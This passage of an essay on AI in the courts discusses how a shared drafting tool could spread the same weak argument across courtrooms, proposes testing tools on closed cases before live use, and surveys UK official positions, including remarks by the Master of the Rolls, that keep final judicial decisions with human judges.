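Hochman compares the problem to a tentative ruling from a law clerk, so it did not begin with AI, but AI changes its scale. Six judges with six clerks get six different first drafts, with different blind spots. If all six judges use the same tool, the same weak argument could look strong in every courtroom, and comparing one judge's rulings with another's would not reveal the weakness.

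The best protection is for the judge to decide before reading the draft. That takes seconds for an unopposed request for more time, but for a complicated motion it takes most of the time the draft would have saved. So the objection is much stronger against AI bench memos and tentative rulings than against routine orders or data entry, where courts could reasonably move faster.

Separating testing from use would also resolve much of the dispute. A court can try a tool on its hardest closed cases in the first month and learn what it gets wrong, while still using AI only to write minutes in live work. Ho and Martin propose a secure testing space, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try the most advanced models. A promising test may create pressure to start using the tool early, which is another reason to write down the pass marks first.

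### What official bodies would keep for people

Official bodies agree most firmly that AI should not make final decisions. The English judiciary's position statement bars AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. The American consortium's "unacceptable" level covers much the same uses. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan for Justice* likewise sets out the general principle that AI should support human judgment, not replace it.

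There is less agreement about the work that leads up to a decision. HMCTS, the courts service, accepts in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026) that AI may in future assist with some aspects of judicial decision-making, though not replace the judge's final determination. Four days later, the Ministry of Justice said that AI would play no role in judicial decision-making in the Crown Court, even though the new assistants are meant to analyse cases. An analysis that a judge reads before ruling plays some role in the ruling, so the ministry can only be promising that AI won't make the final choice.

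Even the rule on final decisions may not last for every kind of case. In April 2026, Vos predicted that programs would be able to decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges" (Local Government Lawyer, *Routine judicial decision-making "will be informed or directed by machines"*). He has also said that human judges must be central to final decisions affecting people's lives (New Law Journal, *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age*, 2026). He reconciled the two views when he told an audience in Sydney that lawyers and judges should resist autonomous decisions by machines unless the parties had given fully informed consent (Sinha, *UK judge says AI will decide cases*, 2026).

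Asking the parties to consent to a machine's decision would suit two companies arguing over an invoice better than a tenant facing eviction, who may agree only because the wait for a judge is too long. Vos's own main reason for caution is that a court is the last resort. Once appeals are over, nobody can usually correct a wrong judgment, so making a final decision does not qualify as a low-risk task, however accurate the tool becomes.

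The Master of the Rolls once thought people would never accept machines making emotional or deeply human decisions, but he has become less certain. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, he accepted that some people might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a child custody decision.
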